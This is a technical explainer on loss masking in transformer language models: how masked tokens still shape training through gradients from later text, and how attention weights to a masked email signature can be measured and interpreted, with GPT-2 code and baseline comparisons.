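# Attention weights as evidence that masked tokens are still used as context

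## Masked tokens, attention, and what it means to use a token

A language model learns by predicting text one piece at a time, and a number called the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. Developers can use a loss mask to turn off the loss for chosen pieces of the training text while leaving those pieces in the input. They do this for private data, toxic text or users' prompts when they want a model that can read such text but has not been trained to write it.

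Suppose a company trains an email assistant on its staff's messages. It doesn't want the assistant to recite the names, phone numbers and street addresses in their signatures, so it puts a loss mask on every signature. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) tried this on a small model with an invented signature in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, and they argue that a model trained this way can still learn to use the masked tokens as context. The company might then want to know whether the assistant still reads signatures when it writes, for example whether a Michigan address at the end of an earlier message in the thread changes the reply. The obvious check is to look at the model's attention weights, which give the share that each position in the text takes from each earlier position. How far they answer the question depends on how attention works and on what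 "reads" means.

### How a transformer reads its context

A token is the unit of text that a model handles: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a program picks a token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. In training the text already exists, and the model predicts each token $x_i$ from the tokens before it, $x_{<i}$. The loss for that token is

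$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

which is close to zero if the model gave the actual token a high probability and grows as that probability falls.

Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The original transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the output; many later language models keep only the decoder. In a decoder-only model, each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position. Each of the model's layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, applied in turn, and each part adds its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the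 original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at position $i$ into probabilities for token $i+1$.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention moves content from one position to another. This is a good reason to look at attention. If the Michigan address changes a word further down in the reply, attention must have carried information about the address there, perhaps in several steps.

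The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel (Vaswani and colleagues used eight). From the running vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the arrangement to a memory that one searches by content. The query is the request, the keys are the addresses, and the values are the contents stored there. For a head at position $i$,

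$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k} + M_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k} + M_{il}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

- $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$. It is large when the two match.
- $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Without the division by its square root, scores would grow with the size of the vectors, and a head could put nearly all its weight on one position early in training, which makes learning harder.
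- $M_{ij}$ is the mask: 0 where position $i$ may attend to position $j$, and $-\infty$ where it may not.
- The exponentials and the division (together, the softmax) turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The result $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight.
- $o_i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by attention. The head multiplies it by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

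Suppose a head can attend to three positions whose scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mask term for the first position is $-\infty$, its exponential becomes 0, and the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The head stops copying from the blocked position and copies more from the other two, so blocking a token also changes the contributions of the other tokens.

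The weight and the value come from different matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separable from what it copies, so a head can put a large weight on a signature and still copy very little from it.

### Four settings called masking

Every transformer that generates text from left to right uses a causal mask, which sets $M_{ij} = -\infty$ for every position $j$ after $i$. This prevents the model from attending to the token it is supposed to predict. The mask applies the same rule to every token and hides none of them from the tokens that follow.

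A loss mask leaves the attention formula alone. It multiplies each token's loss by a number $m_i$, which is 0 for masked tokens and 1 for the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i m_i\, \ell_i .$$

Kosireddy and Lucas trace the method to Meta's Llama 2 paper. Llama 2's developers used it to teach the model to answer questions without learning to generate them. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) applies it to dangerous text and keeps the masked tokens fully visible to attention. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the masked token is an invented word that appears throughout the training text. The loss never rewards the model for emitting the word, and the stated aim is for the model to condition on it instead of predicting it.

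An attention mask on chosen tokens also works through $M$, but applies only to particular tokens. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes one version, which draws tokens at random and sets their scores to $-\infty$ before the softmax in every head. A token masked this way stays in the input. Its embedding still starts the residual stream at its own position, and the output at that position predicts the next token. The last token of an attention-masked span can therefore affect the prediction of the first token after the span without using attention. Elhage and colleagues call this route from embedding to output the direct path. On its own, it can carry only statistics about which token tends to follow which.

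Removal is the most drastic of the four. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted models that know little medicine. They compared an ordinary loss mask on medical tokens with removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder and also masks the loss there. They saw a trade-off. The loss mask keeps the surrounding text coherent, but it may let the model form useful representations of the medical tokens from context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

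| Setting | Does the model read the token? | Does the loss score its prediction? | Can later tokens attend to it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal mask | Yes | Yes | Yes (earlier ones cannot) |
| Loss mask | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attention mask on chosen tokens | Yes, at the token's own position | Yes, unless a loss mask covers it too | No |
| Removal | No, it reads a placeholder | No | Only to the placeholder |

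The "masked language modelling" of BERT, an older model from Google, is different from all of these. *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) explains that in this method a special mask token replaces some words, and the model has to predict the originals without seeing them. Under a loss mask, the model can see the masked tokens but does not have to predict them.

### Target role and context role

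Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, have a clean way to put the difference between a loss mask and the other settings. Every token takes part in training twice. In its target role, the model learns to predict it from what came before. In its context role, the model learns to use it in predicting what comes after. To separate the roles they write the loss with two copies of the text, a context stream $c$ and a target stream $y$:

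$$\mathcal{L}(c, y) = \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid c_{<i}).$$

Ordinary training uses the same text as the target $y$ and the context $c$. A loss mask removes a token from $y$ but leaves it in $c$. In one of their examples, the word "lead" has wrongly replaced another word after "My Tasks will". With a loss mask, the model isn't trained to predict "lead" there, but it still reads "lead" when it predicts the words that follow.

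A token that is good as a target is not necessarily good as context. Yuan and colleagues tested this by corrupting text. They trained GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, from scratch on 9 billion tokens, with about a tenth of the tokens replaced by wrong ones in only the targets, only the context, or both. Some replacements were random. Others came from a language model that chose words fitting the preceding text, so they were much easier to predict (an average loss of 6.6, against 17.4 for random ones). The predictable replacements did less damage than the random ones as targets but more as context, where damage means a higher loss on clean text afterwards. The gaps were small (0.06 to 0.09 for targets and 0.04 to 0.07 for context, at this rate of corruption in two further model families), but the order held in every model and training setting they tried. A token's own loss is therefore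 a poor guide to its effect as context, and setting that loss to zero removes the token only as a target.

Using a masked token as context also requires later tokens to predict. If a signature is the last line of a training text, the model learns nothing from that text about how to use it. When another message follows the signature in a thread, the signature could help the model predict every scored token of that message.

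### What counts as use

The question about the email assistant concerns the finished model, so it needs a definition that does not mention training. The usual one is counterfactual: a model uses a token's content if changing that content, with everything else fixed, changes the model's later predictions. Write $s$ for the signature, $s'$ for a different signature and $r$ for the rest of the text before position $t$. The model uses the signature at position $t$ if

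$$p(x_t \mid s, r) \neq p(x_t \mid s', r).$$

*MindCraft* (2025) takes the same notion from causal inference and illustrates it with a film review in which "terrible" replaces "great" and the other words stay the same.

Keeping everything else fixed takes care, because deleting the signature would also shift every later token to a new position, and that shift might partly explain a changed reply. Yuan and colleagues therefore prefer replacement to deletion, and a fair test of the assistant would swap in another signature with the same number of tokens. A program that samples tokens can also write two different replies to the same email, so a different reply after a swap is weak evidence that the swap caused the difference. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) handles this by reusing the first run's random numbers in the second. Comparing the token probabilities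 on one fixed reply, before any sampling, is simpler and also prevents an early difference in wording from causing all the later ones.

Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy, because almost any swap will change some probability in the sixth decimal place. In practice, what matters is how large the effect is compared with that of a similar but irrelevant change. The result also depends on the swap. Changing one digit of a phone number may not affect the reply, even if changing the country where the sender works would change it considerably. And if the sender's name also appears in the first line of the email, changing it only in the signature may have no effect, even if the model would have relied on the signature had the first line been missing. Finding no effect from one swap is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the signature altogether.

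Researchers often report two other facts about a token that are easier to establish than use, and neither amounts to it.

One meaning of "using" a token is that heads attend to it. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT over half of all attention went to the separator, a token that only marks where a stretch of text ends. An even spread would have given it about 1/64. Yet they estimated that changing these weights would hardly change BERT's output. They tentatively suggest that a head attends to the separator when the head's usual function does not apply.

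The other is that the token's identity, or some property of it, is encoded, meaning that a probe (a small trained classifier) can recover it from the model's internal vectors. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probes measure which information is available, not what the model does with it. The two can differ widely. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance, on trials where the model itself had answered wrongly.

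Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a probe for a grammatical property on BERT's vectors, erased the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Erasing detailed parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 94% to 12%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it to 56%. Probes had identified where phrases begin and end with 85% and 83% accuracy, but erasing that information improved BERT's predictions very slightly. This doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries, because the erasure came late in the network and BERT may have used them earlier. When the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, as it is in training, the same erasure lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 and 1.5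 percentage points.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* studied image models that count objects and found that swapping the vectors of some middle-layer tokens flipped the model's answer, even though probes could decode little about the count from those tokens.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared attention, encoding and use in a two-layer model with one head per layer, small enough to check thoroughly. The model had to close nested brackets of many types correctly. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but on the harder versions of the task, erasing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy at all. Related tests indicated that such directions still help the head find the right bracket, so calling them unused would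 be too strong. At each closing bracket, the second-layer head put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by 1.4. The attention weight did point to the token the model used, but the blocking experiment was needed to establish this. A single earlier token settles the answer in these tasks, as a signature in an email thread rarely does, and Sharma and colleagues caution that this may favour such sharply focused attention.

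## How a token with no loss still trains the model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, in many small steps. At each step a program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. A masked token can therefore train the model only if part of the gradient depends on it. With $\theta$ for the parameters, the gradient of the masked loss is

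$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_i m_i \nabla_\theta \ell_i .$$

Suppose a signature takes up tokens 5 to 8 of an email thread and the next message starts at token 9. Then $m_5$ to $m_8$ are 0, which removes the four loss terms that would train the model to predict the signature. The terms from token 9 onwards remain, and because the model made those predictions with the signature in its input, their gradients run back through the vectors it computed for the signature.

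Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient by position. Write $\theta_j$ for the parameters as the model uses them at position $j$. With the mask weights added to their formula, position $j$ contributes

$$\underbrace{m_{j+1}\nabla_{\theta_j}\ell_{j+1}}_{\text{prediction}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i>j+1} m_i \nabla_{\theta_j}\ell_i}_{\text{state}} .$$

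The first part trains the position to predict the next token. The second trains it to produce keys and values that help later positions. At position 5 the first part is zero, because token 6 is masked, but the second still contains the losses for token 9 and everything after it.

Monea and colleagues argue that these two jobs compete for the same vector. When they gave each job its own stream of vectors, validation loss fell at all five model sizes they tried (53 million to 1.7 billion parameters) and was lower than in a control with the same extra computation. With a loss mask, most masked positions are not trained to predict the next token, which could make their vectors slightly better records for later text. This is a guess, because the experiments did not vary the loss mask and the same matrices still do both jobs everywhere else.

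### The gradient through one attention head

A head at position $i$ outputs $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Let $g_i = \partial \mathcal{L} / \partial o_i$ be the gradient at that output, which includes contributions from every unmasked loss that depends on $o_i$. A masked token at position $j$ affects the output through its value vector $v_j$ and its attention score $s_{ij}$ (the input to the softmax).

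The value path is short. The output contains $v_j$ multiplied by $a_{ij}$, so this head position sends back $a_{ij}\, g_i$, and the total over all positions that attend to the token is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i a_{ij}\, g_i .$$

For the score path, note that raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others, because the weights add up to 1:

$$\frac{\partial a_{il}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{il}\,(\mathbb{1}[l=j] - a_{ij}).$$

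A change in the weight $a_{il}$ changes the loss at the rate $g_i \cdot v_l$. Multiplying the two and summing over $l$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\Big(g_i \cdot v_j - \sum_l a_{il}\, g_i \cdot v_l\Big) = a_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i).$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives both results for a single head. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) has the same two terms for attention over a network's layers instead of its tokens, so the terms come from the softmax average and do not depend on the inputs being text.

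The vector $v_j - o_i$ is the direction in which the output moves when the head gives more weight to token $j$. If its dot product with $g_i$ is negative, moving the output that way lowers the loss. Say the masked token has weight 0.2, with $g_i \cdot v_j = -0.6$ and $g_i \cdot o_i = -0.1$. Then $g_i \cdot (v_j - o_i) = -0.5$, and the score gradient is 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. Training subtracts the gradient, so a step of size 1 raises the score by 0.1. If the other scores stay fixed, the token's weight goes from 0.2 to about 0.216. With a dot product of +0.5, the weight would fall to about 0.184.

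Neither formula contains $m_j$, the mask weight of the token that the head attends to. The loss mask affects the gradient only through $g_i$, which is zero if no unmasked prediction depends on the head's output. Given the same $g_i$, weights and values, a masked token receives the same gradient as an unmasked one.

Real training steps are much smaller than 1. Training can also change a score only by changing matrices that every token shares, so the effect of one signature is mixed with the effects of all the other text in the batch. The score gradients for one head at one position add up to zero, so tokens compete for attention. A masked token's score can rise while its weight falls if another token's score rises more.

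Agarwal and colleagues point out a feedback loop. If a token's value helps, attention to it grows, and the larger weight gives the value a larger gradient, which makes it more helpful still. The loop is hard to start because both gradients are proportional to the weight, so a head that gives a token a weight of 0.001 gets very little signal that more attention to it would help. Their derivation covers one head, and they simulated the loop only on toy tasks, so it is a better guide to the direction of changes in attention and values than to their speed.

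*AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) estimates how much each response token contributes to fine-tuning, both as a label and as context, and then masks the losses of the least valuable ones. To save computation, it drops the score path between positions and keeps only the value path, on the grounds that the score path shrinks as heads get wider if attention is already concentrated. This may be fine for estimating a token's total contribution, but the approximation can't be used to predict attention weights, because the score path is what trains the model to attend more or less to a token.

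### Gradients beyond the head

A masked token's key and value are computed from its residual stream vector, so the gradient flows back through them to whatever produced that vector. Which parameters it reaches depends on the number of layers. *Gradient Flow in Conditional Generation*, a web page that works through a loss-masked prompt in a model with one attention layer, says that the key and value matrices receive gradient from the prompt tokens, while the query matrix, output matrix and feed-forward part receive none. This is nearly right for one layer, because at a prompt position those parts affect only that position's own prediction. In a model with two or more layers, the lower layers' queries and feed-forward parts help build the vector that higher layers use, so they also receive gradient from masked positions.

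An experiment in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows how much learning can depend on the gradient that reaches earlier positions through attention. The researchers trained two-layer models on sequences whose first half was random and whose second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed "A" in the first half. The first layer has to mark each token that comes after an "A" so that the second layer can find it. Because the first half is random, the marks don't help predict it. When the researchers blocked the gradient from passing back through the keys and values of earlier positions, the models could still attend to every token, but they never learned the task.

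The first-half tokens in this experiment did have a loss, but that loss could not teach the model anything about the marks. The model could learn to represent the marks only through the loss on later tokens, which is also how it learns to represent loss-masked tokens, so the first-half tokens are a good stand-in for them.

Masked tokens also benefit from training that doesn't pass through them. The model uses the same matrices at every position, so whatever it learns from unmasked text also applies to masked text. If "Michigan" appears in the bodies of many emails, the model has learned a good deal about the word by the time it processes it in a signature. Rofin and colleagues tried to measure the two contributions in a model trained on random games of Othello, a board game. They estimated what had trained the model to represent squares with no bearing on which moves were legal next. The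 95% interval was −4.7 to 2.7 for the immediate prediction, which had no clear effect, 0.6 to 3.1 for losses at later positions, and 2.9 to 9.9 for shared parameters. If text behaves similarly, much of what a model learns about masked tokens comes from places where they, or similar tokens, were not masked.

### Two effects that are easy to miss

The last position of a masked span has a direct loss. In the example, position 8 holds the last token of the signature and predicts token 9, the first token of the next message. Token 9 is not masked, so $m_9 = 1$ and the prediction part of position 8's gradient is kept. That prediction trains every part of the model at position 8, including the query matrix and feed-forward part of a one-layer model. Position 4, just before the signature, has no direct loss even though its own token is unmasked, because it predicts the signature's first token, which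 is masked.

A developer who wants no direct loss at any signature position has to mask token 9 as well. Monea and colleagues did something similar when they switched off the loss at each end-of-document token, but their aim was to keep the model from learning to predict the start of an unrelated document from that token.

The other effect concerns the masked token as a possible output. The model gives every token $w$ in its vocabulary a score $z_w$ (a logit) and turns these into probabilities with a softmax. Where the actual next token is $y$, the gradient on the logit is

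$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_w} = p_w - \mathbb{1}[w = y].$$

If the model gives "Michigan" a probability of 0.02 and the next token is "Ohio", the gradient for the "Michigan" logit is +0.02, and training lowers that logit a little. If the next token is "Michigan", the gradient is −0.98, and training raises the logit a lot. A loss mask removes the large upward pushes that the signatures would have supplied, but the small downward pushes continue at every unmasked position where some other token comes next. If a token occurs only inside masked spans, these pushes only lower its logit.

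The same happens to the token's output vector, which the model compares with the final vector at each position to get the logit. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) describes how the correct token's output vector is pulled towards the final vector, while the other tokens' vectors are pushed away in proportion to their probabilities. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects rare tokens in a six-layer model. They kept the pull in every run and switched parts of the push on and off. Perplexity on rare tokens (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) was almost ten times as high when they left on the push from positions where a more common token came next as when they switched it off. Tokens that are always masked don't even get the pull that these rare tokens had.

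The push is still not a reliable way to keep a signature private. It weakens as the probability falls, and it doesn't act after "Regards,", where a signature is most likely to start, because the next token is masked and the prediction gets no gradient. Any suppression there has to carry over from other contexts.

### Tied embeddings

Many small models use the same matrix for input embeddings and output vectors. GPT-2 ties them, as do Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters, but not those with 8 billion or more. In an untied model, lowering a masked token's probability as a wrong answer changes its output vector but not its input embedding, which changes only when the token is used as context. In a tied model, the gradients from both uses change the same vector, so making a token less likely as an output also changes its representation as an input.

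Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the output side dominates early in training. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output matrix and 0.53 with the untied input matrix. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but scaling up the input gradients during training reduced the bias, which supports their explanation. They did not study masked tokens, but their result is a reason to suspect that in a small GPT-2-style model trained with a loss mask, the masked tokens' embeddings reflect their role as wrong answers more than they would in an untied model.

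### Zero loss, unlikelihood loss and removal

Instead of switching off a token's own loss, a developer can use the unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for predicting the token:

$$\ell^{\text{UL}}_k = -\log\big(1 - p(x_k \mid x_{<k})\big).$$

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models from repeating themselves, and added it to the ordinary loss. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* uses it in place of the ordinary loss on high-risk tokens. If the model gives such a token a probability of 0.3, the gradient on its logit is −0.7 under the ordinary loss, 0 under a loss mask and +0.3 under the unlikelihood loss. The unlikelihood loss also raises the logits of all the other tokens, in proportion to their probabilities.

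The unlikelihood loss generally pushes a token down by an amount equal to the token's probability, as ordinary training does wherever a different token is the correct answer. But the unlikelihood loss acts in contexts where the token really came next, and there the model is likely to give it a high probability. Labelling errors also do more harm with this loss, because it trains the model against harmless text that a classifier has wrongly flagged, while a loss mask only removes that text as a target. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, the unlikelihood loss covers only text with a toxicity score above 0.99, while the loss mask also covers doubtful cases.

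Both objectives leave the masked token in the input, so the model gets gradients from later text either way. But the unlikelihood loss also produces gradients inside the span. If the span is the name "Anna Reed", the model is penalized at "Anna" for predicting "Reed", and heads at that position can learn to attend to earlier masked tokens because doing so helps make "Reed" less likely. Attention within the span can then grow for a reason unrelated to predicting the text that follows.

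Replacing a token with a placeholder cuts off the gradient through its content, because the keys and values at that position are computed from the placeholder. Losses on later text can train the model to handle the gap, but not to use the missing word. The word is still in the vocabulary, so losses on other tokens continue to push its logit down slightly.

### What this predicts about attention

Attention to a loss-masked signature should grow only at positions where the signature helps predict the next message, such as a greeting that contains the sender's name, and only if it adds to what the head already gets from other tokens. If the head already copies the sender's name from the first line of the email, $v_j$ for the name in the signature may be close to $o_i$, and the score gradient is then near zero however informative the signature is on its own. Low attention after training therefore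 doesn't show that the loss mask hid the signature from the model.

High attention is also ambiguous if the company fine-tunes an existing model. That model learned from ordinary text, with names and addresses included in the loss, so it already attends to them. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, for instance, the base model often copied authors' names from the questions before any fine-tuning. The masked loss has no term that lowers attention to a token because it is masked, so the old pattern can persist. Finding out what the masked training taught the model requires comparing its attention before and after that training.

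## How to measure attention to a masked span

An attention weight belongs to one head at one position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a 50-token reply gives 7,200 measurements of attention to a signature, most of which are irrelevant to the question. It is safer to start with one position, keep the heads separate, and average only at the end.

### Choosing the position

Suppose the assistant's reply begins "Hi Anna", and the name appears earlier only in the masked signature. The model predicts "Anna" from the vector at "Hi", so the relevant attention weights are those at "Hi". In general, the weights that directly affect the prediction of token $t$ are $a_{t-1,j}$.

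Reading the weights at "Anna" itself can exaggerate attention to the signature, because the name is already in the input at that position and some heads attend to earlier copies of the current words. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows a head in GPT-2 small that focuses on words in repeated phrases. If the tokenizer splits the name into pieces, the right position is the one that predicts the first piece, because the model can often guess the later pieces from the first.

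A good position to measure from is the token whose probability changes most when another signature is swapped in and the reply stays fixed. The position shouldn't be chosen for its high attention to the signature, because that would make the measurement circular. Every model in the comparison should be given that same reply as input.

### Extracting the weights

Hugging Face's open-source library Transformers can return attention weights for GPT-2. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation describes the output as one tensor per layer, with the heads kept separate and the softmax already applied. The last two dimensions are the attending position and the position it attends to. For a predicted token at index `t` (counting from 0) and a list `span` of the signature's indices, this is enough:

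```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    path, attn_implementation="eager").eval()
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(input_ids, output_attentions=True)

# layers x heads x earlier positions
w = torch.stack([layer[0, :, t - 1, :] for layer in out.attentions])
share = w[:, :, span].sum(-1)
share_without_first = share / w[:, :, 1:].sum(-1)
```

The word `"eager"` selects the plain implementation of attention, which stores the full matrix of weights. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* also lists faster ones: SDPA (a routine built into the PyTorch framework, and the default), FlashAttention and FlexAttention. They compute the same output with less memory because they never store the full matrix, so they cannot return it. According to PyTorch, its fast routines use memory of order $N$ for a text of $N$ tokens, compared with $N^2$ for eager attention. In the forum thread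 *Help me understand output_attentions*, a user of Whisper, a speech recognition model, could not get the weights because the model's SDPA and FlashAttention code rejected requests for them.

Eager attention needs a modest amount of memory for a small model. At GPT-2's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the 144 heads produce about 151 million weights, or roughly 600 megabytes at four bytes each. For a larger model or a longer text, a program can instead record the queries and keys and compute the softmax only for the position of interest.

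Old scripts may need changes because, according to the forum post *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, an upgrade changed the library's default from eager attention to SDPA. The poster's fine-tuned GPT-2 also gave different outputs after a later upgrade, even with eager attention selected. It's sensible to run every model in a comparison on one version of the library, and to check that each model gives nearly the same token probabilities under eager attention as under the routine used to train it. A code change shown on SemanticDiff fixed a fault in which SDPA and FlashAttention did not apply some of GPT-2's optional scaling settings and gave no warning. A model trained with those settings under the faulty code would have different attention weights when switched to eager attention.

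A few checks catch most other errors:

- Each row of weights should add up to 1. If it doesn't, the model may still be in training mode, where GPT-2 by default randomly drops a tenth of its attention weights. The call to `.eval()` turns this off.
- Weights on later positions should be 0, because of the causal mask.
- If the span has an attention mask as well as a loss mask, its share should be exactly 0. Hugging Face warns of a common mistake here: eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so a mask made of the decimal numbers 1.0 and 0.0 excludes nothing.

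### The attention share and the first token

For one head at position $i$, the attention share of a span $S$ is the sum

$$A_i(S) = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}.$$

When BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, Clark and colleagues also add up the attention weights to those pieces. For attention from a split word, they average the weights over its pieces, so that each word's weights still add up to 1.

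Suppose a 100-token context contains a 20-token signature, and one head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token of the context, 0.10 to the signature and 0.30 to the other 79 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the signature 20/100 = 0.20. The actual share is half of that, so the head seems to underweight the signature.

But a large weight on the first token is normal. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention in GPT-2 small went there on average, and over 97% in some heads. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 405B, a much larger model from Meta. Such a token is called an attention sink and, like BERT's separator, seems to take the attention that a head has no better place for. Vig and Belinkov therefore left it out of their analysis. Doing the same here gives

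$$\frac{0.10}{1 - 0.60} = 0.25 \quad\text{against an even share of}\quad \frac{20}{99} \approx 0.20.$$

Now the head seems to give slightly more attention to the signature tokens. Each gets 0.005 on average, compared with about 0.0038 for each of the other 79 tokens.

Both calculations are correct. The 0.10 is the signature's weight in the average of value vectors that the head outputs, while the 0.25 is the signature's share of the weight that doesn't go to the first token. It's best to report both, because the adjusted share can be large even when the head gives almost all its weight to the first token. For example, a head that gives 0.97 to the first token and 0.0075 to the signature also has an adjusted share of 0.25.

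The adjustment assumes that the first token lies outside the span. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a start token by default, so the first token is whatever the text begins with. When developers put a loss mask on users' prompts, the prompt often comes first, and the sink is then part of the masked span. A prompt could get 0.60 or more of a head's attention for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Leaving its first token out of both the span and the total fixes this. Adding a start token only for the measurement is riskier if training didn't use one. When Barbero and colleagues removed the start token from Google's Gemma 7B, its attention patterns became much smoother, so the token's presence can change the attention being measured.

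Other tokens can attract attention by default too. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's deep heads often attend to periods and commas, which are common in addresses and phone numbers. Checking the weight on each token of the signature before relying on the sum would show whether punctuation accounts for much of it.

### Recency and the content of the span

An even spread is a poor guess for many heads, because they attend more to certain distances whatever the text contains. Four of BERT's 144 heads give more than half of their attention, on average, to the previous token. If a message starts right after a signature, a head like this gives the signature a large share of its attention when the model predicts the message's first token, and would do the same for any other text in that position.

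Even a pattern that looks meaningful can be of this kind. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that head 11 in layer 4 matched grammatical relations best, with 42% of its attention connecting grammatically related words. The head simply attends to the previous token, and in their texts the previous token had a 42% chance of being related to the current one. They identified such heads by measuring how much the weights vary between texts. With $\bar a_{ij}$ for a head's average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all texts, the measure is

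$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum |a_{ij} - \bar a_{ij}|}{2 \sum a_{ij}},$$

where the sums run over all texts and pairs of positions. It is 0 for a head with the same pattern in every text and can't exceed 1. Head 11 in layer 4 scored 0.004.

The same averages give a better baseline than an even spread. If a signature is at positions 60 to 79 and the prediction is made at position 100, the baseline is the average share of attention that this head gives from position 100 to positions 60 to 79 in other emails. Each head needs its own baseline because the typical attention distance varies widely between heads, even within one layer.

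Replacing the span in a single email tests the same thing more directly. Suppose 20 tokens of a weather report replace the signature, with similar punctuation and at the same distance from the prediction. If the head gives them the same share of its attention, the span's length and position are enough to explain the head's attention to the signature. If the share drops, the head responds to something about signatures.

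Replacing the signature with another person's of the same length then shows whether the head's attention depends on this particular signature. If the share of attention stays the same, the swap can show that the weight doesn't depend on the name, but the head may still copy the name. A head that attends to the name in any signature would give "Anna" and "Mark" the same weight but copy different value vectors, and the reply would change with the name.

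Comparison with a randomly initialised model rules out effects of the architecture and the code. Hugging Face's library builds such a model when given only a configuration. With GPT-2's default settings, a rough calculation gives scaled attention scores a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the first layer, so the weights stay fairly close to even and the signature should get about 0.20. A very different result probably means an error in the script, such as the wrong span indices. The comparison is weak evidence of what the model learned in training, because almost any trained head will differ from an even spread. Clark and colleagues used a stricter version to test how much grammar BERT's attention patterns contain. They kept BERT's trained embeddings and randomised the other weights, so that the inputs still distinguished words meaningfully.

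### Separating the mask from the fine-tuning

None of these comparisons measures the effect of the loss mask. Suppose a head in the loss-masked assistant gives the signature an adjusted share of 0.25, well above what an unrelated span gets. The table shows four invented histories that would each produce this same share.

| Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without the loss mask | Fine-tuned with the loss mask | Effect of the mask |
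| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None, and fine-tuning changed nothing |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None, though fine-tuning raised attention |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Lower by 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Higher by 0.15 |

Attention in the loss-masked model alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. The model before fine-tuning shows which attention was already there, but any later change could come from training on emails in general. Isolating the mask's effect requires a model that went through the same fine-tuning without the mask. The effect is then the difference between the third and second columns. The starting value cancels out of that difference but is still needed to tell the first row from the second.

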